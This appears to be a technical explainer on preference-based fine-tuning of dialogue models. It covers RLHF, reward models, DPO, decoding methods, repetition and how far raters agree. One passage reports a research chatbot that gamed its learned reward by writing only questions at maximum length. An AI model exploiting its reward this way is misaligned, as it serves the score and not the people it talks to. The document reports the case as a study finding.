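# Training Dialogue Models on Human Preferences: Fluency, Repetition, Engagingness and Whether Raters Agree on Quality

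## How dialogue models are trained on human preferences, and how agreement is measured

A dialogue model is a language model that converses with people. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and the much smaller systems that researchers built in the late 2010s to make small talk. Such a model usually learns first to predict text from a large collection of human writing, and later learns from people's judgments of its own replies. This later stage, called preference-based fine-tuning, trains the model to produce replies that get higher ratings from people or from a model that predicts people's ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

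The people who judge the replies are raters. Papers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Developers train a model on some raters' choices, then use other raters' choices to check whether the training worked. If raters have different ideas of what makes a reply better, this causes problems in both training and evaluation.

### Learning to predict text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Sounds" a probability of 0.2 as the first word and then "fun" a probability of 0.1 as the second, the reply "Sounds fun" has a probability of 0.02.

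Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the text in the training data becomes as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability of each token:

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply, and each probability depends on the conversation so far and the earlier tokens of the reply. The loss for "Sounds fun" is 1.96, using natural logarithms. Raising the probability of "fun" from 0.1 to 0.4 would cut it to 1.26.

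In *What makes a good conversation?*, See et al. (2019) trained a small chatbot first on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and responses, then on PersonaChat, a set of about 9,000 conversations in which two crowdworkers play assigned characters and get to know each other. The model learned to write what a Twitter user or PersonaChat crowdworker would probably have written next.

The next-word prediction loss does not measure whether a reply is good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, likewise warn against expecting too much from a model trained only to predict the next word. In conversation, chatbots trained this way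 tended to be dull and to repeat themselves.

Researchers turned to human judges to detect such faults because the older automatic scores, though cheaper, work badly for conversation. Many of these scores count the words that a model's reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, point out that the question "What are you doing tonight?" has many good answers with hardly a word in common. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, also criticises word overlap and adds that such scores become even less trustworthy once developers optimise for them.

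### From choices to a reward

Preference-based fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has had some supervised training on good examples of the task. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model. They then give the model a set of prompts (in dialogue, a prompt is the conversation so far) and sample two or more replies to each, most commonly two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper from 2019, used four so that raters would judge more replies for each prompt they had to read.

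Raters then say which reply is better. This is a pairwise comparison when there are two replies, and an overall preference when the rater gives a single verdict without giving a reason or naming an attribute. Lambert notes in the book's chapter on preference data that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also remove a source of noise found in scores, since some raters score more generously than others. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) gives this as a reason for comparing whole dialogues side by side.

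The comparison also discards a lot of information. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, with no option for a tie. In the Anthropic case and others, developers reduced the answer to a binary signal before training, so strong and slight preferences counted equally. The comparison also shows only that one reply was better than the other, when both may be wrong or both excellent.

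Outsiders can rarely examine these choices. Developers who buy preference data work out long instructions with the vendor, covering priorities and corner cases. But Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a score. Developers typically take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs one number. They train it on the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons:

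P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Suppose reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.2. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it can't be used to compare the reply with replies to other prompts.

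Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Over many comparisons, the scores of replies that raters favour rise relative to the others. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It calls the Bradley–Terry model deliberately minimal, meaning that the model does not imply that human values really are a single number. One choice between two replies does not show how much the rater cared about caution and how much about concision. A prediction of 73% could mean that all raters waver, or that about a quarter of them consistently want something else.

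The reward model now stands in for the raters, and developers train the language model to score well with it. They do not let it chase the score freely. For each reply the quantity to maximise is

reward − β × log(P_trained / P_reference)

where P_trained and P_reference are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the reply, and β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Averaged over the trained model's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The usual tool for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

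A small example shows what β does. Suppose the reference model gives only two replies to a prompt, a dull one 80% of the time and a lively one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The best compromise multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The lively reply's probability rises to 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

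Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it was trained on, so a language model that strays too far from them may get high scores for replies that no rater would endorse. Second, the penalty preserves variety, because a model trained only to maximize reward could settle on a single high-scoring answer. To address the first problem, some projects return to the raters during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a version in which researchers keep collecting raters' choices and periodically retrain the reward model.

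Under this compromise, a reply's reward equals β × log(P_trained / P_reference) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, therefore puts the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

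### The attributes and the questions behind them

An overall preference doesn't show what made a reply better, so researchers who wanted to know asked about particular attributes. Most of the questions below come from See and colleagues, who had crowdworkers chat with a model for six turns and then answer a questionnaire. The other two come from ACUTE-EVAL, in which raters read two complete conversations and choose between the speakers.

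| Attribute | Meaning | A question that raters answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The text is grammatical and reads naturally | "How naturally did this user speak English?" |
| Repetitiveness | The model repeats words or ideas within a reply, across turns, or from its partner | "How repetitive was this user?" |
| Coherence | A reply makes sense and fits what came before | "How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense?" |
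| Engagingness | The person enjoys the conversation or wants to continue it | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" Alternatively, in a comparison: "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" |
| Usefulness (or helpfulness) | A reply helps the person do or learn what they wanted | "Which speaker is more knowledgeable?" (a partial substitute) |
| Human-likeness (or humanness) | A reply seems to come from a person | "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" |

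Usefulness fits this scheme least well. See and colleagues did not ask about it, and their raters were there to chat and had no task to complete. The knowledge question in the table comes from conversations about Wikipedia topics and measures at most one part of usefulness, since a knowledgeable speaker can still be unhelpful. In other work, the meaning of usefulness depends on the task. *Bridging the Gap* counts translation quality, summary relevance and the ability to follow instructions as forms of helpfulness.

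Even ratings of simple qualities such as fluency and repetition depend on how the text is shown to raters. See and colleagues corrected the chatbot's capitalisation and spacing before raters saw its messages, because raw lowercase text interfered with the fluency ratings. Repetition ratings depend on how much of the conversation a rater sees. A chatbot may repeat itself within one message, mention its love of hiking in every message, or echo its partner. A rater who sees one message in isolation can catch only the first kind of repetition.

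People can enjoy talking to a chatbot they take to be a machine. In the study by See and colleagues, the most engaging chatbot scored 3.07 out of 4 for enjoyment, not far below the 3.31 for human partners, but it scored 2.42 on the bot-or-human question, against 3.40 for humans. Developers who train a model to be more engaging therefore cannot assume that it will also seem more human, or the reverse.

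The way raters are asked to judge chatbots also affects the results. See and colleagues built chatbots that used rarer, more specific words, and expected raters to find them more interesting. On a four-point scale, one of these chatbots scored only slightly higher than the version it was meant to improve on, 3.06 against 2.96. When other raters saw conversations from the same two chatbots side by side, they picked the more specific one 84% of the time. The researchers suspected that raters using the scale had partly scored the task, which was the same for every chatbot, and that people apply different standards to a word like "interesting". A clear winner in a side-by-side comparison doesn't show that raters share a standard, because they may choose the same chatbot for different reasons.

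### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If two raters judge 100 pairs of replies and choose the same reply in 73 of them, their agreement rate is 73%.

That sounds respectable until one asks what guessing would achieve. With two options, raters who toss coins agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts this baseline. The most common version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

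kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each of the two raters picks the left-hand reply half the time. By chance they would both pick left in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both pick right in another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.73, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. When nearly all the answers are the same, kappa can be low even though the raters rarely disagree.

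Krippendorff's alpha instead equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, this is 1 − 0.27/0.50, or 0.46 again, apart from a small correction for sample size. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, and on a rating scale it can treat a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4.

Papers do not all measure "agreement" the same way, and the differences are large enough to mislead. Li and colleagues tested thirteen wordings of their questions and reported the share of raters who gave the most popular answer to each. For "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", that share was 87.5%, but two raters drawn at random would give the same answer in only 78% of cases (0.875² + 0.125²). For the least successful wording, "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", the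 share was 69.6%, so two raters would agree in 58% of cases, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

Li and colleagues concluded that phrasing matters and kept the wordings with the highest agreement. The idea is sound, but the evidence for any particular wording is thin. They collected about twenty answers per question, all on a single pair of conversations for each task. With so few answers, the gap in agreement between the best question about interestingness (86.7%) and the worst (69.6%) is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The test was also easy, because raters compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak and repetitive chatbot. Raters would presumably disagree more about two good chatbots. The researchers also say that high agreement does not guarantee that raters understood a question as intended.

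Measured agreement also depends on which raters researchers count. In their main procedure, Li and colleagues used a control question that compared a human conversation with a weak chatbot's, and discarded any rater who didn't prefer the human one. See and colleagues also removed low-quality raters before reporting an average kappa of 0.6 for their side-by-side test of interestingness. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they can also remove a careful rater who preferred the chatbot, which makes the remaining raters appear to agree more than the original group did.

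No agreement statistic shows why raters differ. For example, two raters would be expected to produce the kappa of 0.46 above if they both recognized the better reply in 46 of the 100 pairs and guessed on the other 54, agreeing by chance on 27 of those. They would also produce it if neither ever guessed, but one preferred brief replies and the other detailed ones, and these preferences conflicted in 27 pairs. More careful raters would raise agreement in the first case but not in the second.

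See and colleagues read 100 examples and judged that one setting made their chatbot less likely to ignore its partner, but crowdworkers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener with that setting. The researchers guessed that crowdworkers were less tolerant than they were of slightly nonsensical replies and more tolerant of bland, unrelated ones.

Why did developers choose to train models for fluent, coherent, useful, engaging and human-like replies with little repetition? And do raters share a standard when they pick the better reply?

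## Why predicting text alone gives dull and repetitive conversation

Between about 2015 and 2020, many chatbot researchers came to think that maximum likelihood was the wrong training objective for conversation. Their chatbots predicted text well by the standards of the time, but they gave bland answers, got stuck repeating phrases and contradicted themselves. The researchers disagreed about whether these problems came from the training or from how the model chose its words afterwards.

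### Why the likeliest reply is bland

Suppose that 3% of people answer a question about their weekend with "not much", and that the other 97% give one of 970 specific replies, each with a probability of 0.1%. A model could learn these probabilities perfectly and still say "not much" every time, if its developers have it always give the most probable reply. "Not much" is thirty times as probable as any other reply, even though only 3% of people say it.

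*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles. The model's top-ranked reply to both "How old are you?" and "what is your name" was "I don't know". For the question about age, it ranked "Twenty-five" well below that. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contained "I don't know", but this is a high rate for such varied text, and the phrase fits after almost any question.

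Their remedy was to favour replies that suit the particular message. They scored each candidate reply by

log P(reply | message) − λ × log P(reply)

where the second term measures how common the reply is regardless of the message, and λ (lambda) sets how much that counts against it. Suppose "not much" makes up 1% of all replies to anything, while "I went hiking on Saturday" makes up 0.002% of all replies and 0.1% of replies about the weekend. With λ at 1, "not much" scores log(3/1) = 1.1 and the hiking reply scores log(0.1/0.002) = 3.9, so the hiking reply wins.

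The penalty on common sentences sometimes made the model's replies ungrammatical, because fluent sentences are more common than garbled ones. To avoid this, one version of the method penalised only the first few words. Another generated a long list of probable replies and reranked them by how well the original message could be predicted from each reply. On Twitter conversations, the second version raised the number of different word pairs per word of output from 0.107 to 0.270.

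Li, Galley and colleagues blamed bland replies on the likelihood objective, but they changed only how the model chose among replies, not how it was trained. In the weekend example, too, the model's probabilities are exactly right, so a model that drew replies at random according to them would produce "not much" only 3% of the time. If real models had learned accurate probabilities, random drawing would have prevented the bland replies.

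### Loops, and the trouble with drawing at random

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested this with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters. The model continued the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods of choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search tracks several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable text as a whole. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

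They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
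| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling (threshold 0.95) | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the great majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made the next one more probable, even when the phrase was a random string of words. Once the repeated phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding picks it, which makes it more probable still and sustains the loop.

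The perplexities show that people don't write the most probable text, since they keep using words to which the model assigns fairly low probability. Holtzman and colleagues connected this with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers avoid stating the obvious, and conjectured that avoiding the most probable text is a basic property of human language. If so, choosing the most probable text will produce something unlike human writing however good the model is.

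Pure sampling got rid of the loops but often produced nonsense. One passage about stranded whales included an invented animal, the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together receive too much probability. Even if only 2% of the probability at each step belongs to unsuitable tokens, the chance of picking at least one in a 50-token reply is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

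Their solution, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. It rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws the next token at random from the set. The set may hold one token when the next word is nearly certain, and hundreds when many words would fit. The output came close to human text on both measures in the table. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that searching for the most probable text is the wrong way to generate text with a language model.

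### Training against repetition

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues thought better sampling only hid the problem, because the model's probabilities were wrong. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and looked at its top prediction for each next word. That word had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people had written.

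This comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses only the model's top prediction. In the weekend example, the model's probabilities are correct, but its top prediction is "not much" 100% of the time, although people say it 3% of the time.

What happened when they changed the training is better evidence. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that the developers have marked as bad, by adding a penalty:

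unlikelihood loss = −[log(1 − P(bad token 1)) + log(1 − P(bad token 2)) + …]

A bad token adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. In one version of this penalty, the bad tokens were all the earlier words in the text except the correct next word. In another, the model wrote its own continuation, and the penalty applied to any token in a repeated sequence.

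Welleck and colleagues trained their ordinary model for 1,500 more steps, mixing ordinary updates with penalties on its own repeated sequences. Under beam search, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 52.3% to 1.9%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model's perplexity on unseen text hardly changed, going from 25.64 to 25.42. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well but differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves, so likelihood training alone does not determine how repetitive a model will be.

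The two papers' results are compatible. Holtzman and colleagues greatly reduced repetition without changing the model, and Welleck and colleagues did so without random sampling. Holtzman and colleagues expected later work to combine the two approaches.

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied unlikelihood training to dialogue. The ordinary model repeated itself most in long answers to questions, where 61.7% of its word sequences were repeats. The method cut this to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% for people. Raters who compared the answers preferred the less repetitive model.

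Li, Roller and colleagues found a more worrying fault in coherence. After a speaker said they did not like running, the ordinary model gave a higher probability to "I love running" than to "I despise running". Between a contradictory sentence and an unrelated but harmless one, it gave the harmless one the higher probability only 18% of the time. The researchers suspected that contradictions scored well because they share many words with the earlier sentence. Training the model against examples of contradictions raised the figure to 78%.

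A computer can find repeated sequences by counting, but to find contradictions, the researchers needed a dataset built from crowdworkers' labels. This was a step towards learning from human judgment, though the crowdworkers labelled the facts that sentences expressed rather than choosing the replies they preferred.

### Looping in recent models

Loops are now much less of a problem in ordinary chat. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, meaning models fine-tuned on examples of following instructions. It reports that looping became less severe as these examples improved and models got larger. Broken grammar and invented words are also rare in the English of today's leading models. A separate problem is that a model that never loops may still give many people nearly the same answer.

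Severe looping has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They backtrack and recheck often, which gives loops many chances to start. *DTS* (2025) reports that once a reasoning model starts to loop, it is unlikely to stop and tends to use up its whole token allowance without giving a final answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that these models can repeat the same line of thought in ways that filters for repeated word sequences don't catch.

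Other recent work describes the same feedback that Holtzman and colleagues saw in 2019. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains how greedy decoding can keep a model repeating itself until it reaches a length limit. *LoopGuard* (2026) notes that researchers have seen loops in models of various sizes.

The cause of repetition is still in dispute. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sets out two explanations. The first is that models learn it from repetition in the training text. Researchers who trained GPT-2 on more repetitive text got more repetitive output. The second is that circuits inside the network copy earlier text. The two may be connected, since repetition in the training data affects whether copying circuits form. The experiments that best isolate a cause involve training new models, so they cover only a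 few models with similar designs.

### Why word overlap could not serve as the target

If likelihood was the wrong target, developers needed another. The obvious candidate was a score that a computer could calculate for any reply, and machine translation already had several such scores. The best known, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed that scoring replies by their word overlap with a reference reply works badly for conversation. In one example, a speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

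The researchers asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate how appropriate replies were, from 1 to 5. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap score had a correlation of only 0.36 with the volunteers' average ratings. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no automatic score correlated significantly with the ratings. When they split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

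That last figure overstates how much individuals agreed, because averaging over a group removes much of the difference between its members. The median kappa between pairs of volunteers was about 0.55, after the researchers had dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest. The task also made agreement easier, because the replies ranged from ones picked at random to ones written by people. Still, the volunteers clearly responded to something that word overlap didn't measure.

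Training a model to match a single reference reply would probably also have brought back the original problem of dull replies. When a question has many good answers, using common words is the safest way to overlap with whichever one is the reference.

### Three hand-written rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to write down what makes a good conversation. They started with a chatbot that chose replies suited to the message, as in the 2015 work, but it still got stuck. When two copies talked to each other, one said it was going to the restroom, the other said "See you later", and both then kept repeating "See you later".

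They gave each reply three rewards. The first, ease of answering, is high when the reply is unlikely to draw a dull response. They listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary likelihood-trained model to estimate how probable each would be as the next turn:

ease of answering = −average over the eight dull responses of [log P(dull response | reply) / length of dull response]

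Information flow is high when a speaker says something new. The model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward compares a speaker's new message with their previous one. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is near 1 when the messages are similar:

information flow = −log cos(previous message, new message)

A chatbot could score well on both by changing the subject or talking nonsense. Semantic coherence guards against this by checking that the reply is probable given the conversation, and that the partner's last message is probable given the reply:

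semantic coherence = log P(reply | last two turns) / length of reply + log P(partner's last turn | reply) / length of partner's last turn

The total reward was 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × information flow + 0.5 × semantic coherence. If "See you later" scores 2 for ease of answering, 0.05 for information flow because the speaker has just said it, and −2 for coherence, its total is −0.49. If "I'll come with you" scores 4, 0.92 and −3 in the same order, its total is −0.27, a higher reward even though the reply is less predictable.

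Li, Monroe and colleagues had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns and used reinforcement learning to raise the total reward. Judges then compared the trained chatbot with the original.

| What judges compared | New chatbot better | Old chatbot better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, for general quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, for ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
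| Whole simulated conversations, for general quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The new chatbot's conversations were much better than the old one's, though its single replies were hardly better. Its BLEU score was lower, at 1.28 compared with 1.44. However, the judges read conversations between two copies of the same chatbot, so the 72% does not show that people would enjoy talking to it.

The information flow reward also missed longer cycles because it compared only consecutive messages from the same speaker. In one conversation, the two copies kept asking for each other's name and age in turn. Li, Monroe and colleagues accepted that no hand-written formula could cover everything that matters in a conversation and wrote that "ideally the system would instead receive real rewards from humans". Later projects did this by learning rewards from people's ratings.

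### Asking people what was wrong

See and colleagues used human ratings to find out which faults mattered, though they did not train on them. They made 28 configurations of one small chatbot, varying how repetitive and specific it was, how closely it followed the partner's last message and how often it asked questions. More than 100 crowdworkers tested each configuration in a six-turn chat, then answered eight questions, about repetition, interest, sense, fluency, listening, curiosity, human-likeness and enjoyment.

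The developers controlled the chatbot in two ways. Weighted decoding adds a bonus or penalty to the log-probability of certain words as the chatbot writes. For example, a penalty of 3.5 on any word that would repeat a word pair from an earlier message cuts that word's probability, relative to other words, to about 3% of what it was. Conditional training labels each reply in the training data, for instance by whether it contains a question, so the developers can later set how often the chatbot asks questions.

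When the chatbot used beam search, 47% of its word pairs had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. Within a single message, it repeated itself no more than people did.

The table gives average ratings out of 4. The specific and question-asking versions also include the repetition control.

| Version | Enjoyment | Interest | Fluency | Making sense | Listening | Human-likeness |
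|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no controls | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 2.63 | 1.81 |
| Repetition reduced | 2.89 | 2.96 | 3.66 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| More specific words | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.65 | 3.63 | 3.37 | 2.49 |
| Even more specific words | 2.96 | 3.06 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.24 | 2.41 |
| Questions in 48.9% of messages | 2.88 | 2.82 | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.37 | 2.42 |
| Questions in 65.7% of messages | 3.07 | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.53 | 3.23 | 2.42 |
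| Human partner | 3.31 | 3.23 | 3.66 | 3.84 | 3.64 | 3.40 |

Reducing repetition raised the ratings on all eight questions, and the gain in enjoyment, from 2.35 to 2.89, is about four standard errors. Fluency improved even though the control did not target grammar. Crowdworkers may have given a tiresome chatbot lower ratings on every question. The control also reduced the share of messages with a question from 81% to 50%, so less repetition may not explain the whole gain.

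Using more specific words made the chatbot slightly more interesting but somewhat less fluent and sensible. Making the words even more specific made the chatbot much worse. At the strongest setting that crowdworkers tried, fluency fell to 2.67 and enjoyment to 2.40.

Crowdworkers most enjoyed the version that asked questions in 65.7% of its messages, while the version at 48.9% had the best listening score of the question-asking versions. These exact rates deserve little weight, because enjoyment fell only from 3.07 to 2.90 when the rate rose from 65.7% to 80%, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors. The 65.7% rate is also more than twice the 28.8% at which people asked questions in the original conversations, so a chatbot that imitated people perfectly would have asked fewer. See and colleagues warn that people may tolerate constant questions less when a task hasn't told them to get to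 know each other.

On human-likeness, even the best of the 28 configurations scored only 2.73.

### Whether the raters wanted the same thing

All this work shows that likelihood doesn't measure something people notice, but people may still want different things from a conversation. In the main study by See and colleagues, each crowdworker rated only their own conversation, so we can't calculate how much two crowdworkers would have agreed about the same conversation.

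See and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that interest is too subjective to calibrate across crowdworkers, which would explain why their more specific chatbots gained so little in interest ratings. The repetition-controlled chatbot's ratings fit this idea, with a standard deviation of 0.92 for interest and 0.54 for making sense. But differences between the conversations could also have caused some of the variation, and most ratings for making sense were near the top of the scale, which left them less room to vary.

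Crowdworkers who picked the more specific chatbots in the side-by-side comparisons gave various reasons, including more information, better flow and humour.

The raters' background may matter too. Welleck and colleagues compared their best model with an ordinary model that used nucleus sampling. Crowdworkers found the new model's text more natural 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. Language researchers, who did not know which model was which, chose it 83% of the time. The language researchers made only a limited number of judgments, so the gap may be partly chance, but they may also have noticed faults that crowdworkers missed or did not mind.

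A close result does not prove that raters disagree. When Li, Monroe and colleagues' judges split 40% to 36% over single replies, they may have had opposite tastes, or they may have agreed on every item and found the new chatbot better for some messages and worse for others. Three judges assessed each item, but the paper gives only the pooled percentages, which fit either explanation.

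## How engagingness, usefulness and human-likeness became training rewards

Between 2017 and 2022, several research groups replaced hand-written rewards with signals from people. Their chatbots were far weaker than today's, but their work shows how developers moved from scoring particular qualities to asking people which reply was better.

Some groups used people's judgments to decide which replies a model should imitate. Others had a model write several candidate replies and picked one using a score based on those judgments. Still others used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

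### Learning from people's reactions

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot that kept learning from the people it talked to. Crowdworkers first rated its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a 1 as dissatisfied and anything from 3 to 5 as satisfied, and threw out the 2s to keep the groups distinct. They trained a classifier to estimate satisfaction from the conversation, including the person's reaction, since a response such as "What are you talking about?" strongly suggests dissatisfaction.

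When the person's estimated satisfaction was above 0.5, their next message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. When it was lower, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the answer became a different kind of training example.

The chatbot chose its replies from a list, so the researchers tested how often it picked a real person's reply from among 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, it picked correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7%. With all 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

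Hancock and colleagues also tried training the chatbot to imitate its own replies when the classifier rated them highly. The chatbot's accuracy at predicting what a person had said fell from 44.7% to 40.4%. The classifier could spot many failures, but a reply that drew no complaint was not necessarily worth imitating. The accuracy test was also closer to a measure of human-likeness than of enjoyment.

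Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, used people's reactions as rewards. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 exchanges. People could vote replies up or down, but did so too rarely for the votes to be a good training signal. The researchers therefore calculated 30 other measures from the text, such as whether the person laughed, how positive their message was and whether the chatbot had asked a question. They kept the eight that best matched the votes. Upvoted replies did not score higher on conversation length or specific wording, which earlier work had linked to engagement and quality.

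The model was trained offline on saved conversations, without trying out new replies on people. This let the researchers filter out abuse and test the chatbot before releasing it. But a model trained this way, like a reward model in RLHF, can badly overestimate how good unfamiliar replies are. One version, rewarded for asking questions, wrote only questions and made every message as long as possible. To prevent this, the researchers used the same kind of penalty as RLHF and took the lowest of several estimates of future reward.

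Then 80 crowdworkers chatted with the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. In the table, "positive reactions" combines the measures based on people's own messages and is measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Chatbot | Quality | Total of five ratings | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning without safeguards | 1.30 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
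| With safeguards, first version | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| With safeguards, second version | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The safeguards helped a great deal, but the original model still got the best ratings, well above those of the chatbot that drew the most positive reactions. Jaques and colleagues found that their trained chatbots repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had learned a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in a small dataset.

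Chatbots were also trained on one reward at a time. Penalising repetition gave the highest total rating, 15.48, about the same as the original model's within the margin of error. Training a chatbot to produce more laughter and positive messages did not improve its conversations, though both may well be signs of a good conversation.

### Learning from votes on Reddit

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, argued that a single annotator cannot label how engaging a reply is, and that the task needs something more like a mass vote. So they used data from Reddit, where people reply to comments and vote them up or down. They measured a comment's engagement in three ways: the number of direct replies, the length of the longest exchange that followed, and upvotes minus downvotes.

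Raw counts would have been misleading, because early comments and comments in popular forums get more attention. The researchers therefore compared comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other and required a clear difference in feedback. They trained their models with the same formula used to train reward models on pairwise comparisons. The full dataset had 133 million pairs, including some that paired a real reply with a random or machine-written one.

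The trained model picked the comment with more direct replies 75.2% of the time. Choosing the comment to which a dialogue model assigned a higher probability was right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. For net upvotes, the figures were 68.3% and 48.8%, so a comment's probability was almost no help in predicting how people would respond to it.

The three measures favoured different replies, so what counted as "engaging" depended on which measure the developers chose. In one example, the replies respond to the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). "Me too!" scored low on all three measures. A request for a good review paper had the highest predicted score for direct replies, a question about how the technology works had the highest for a long exchange, and an offer of a free textbook had the highest for votes.

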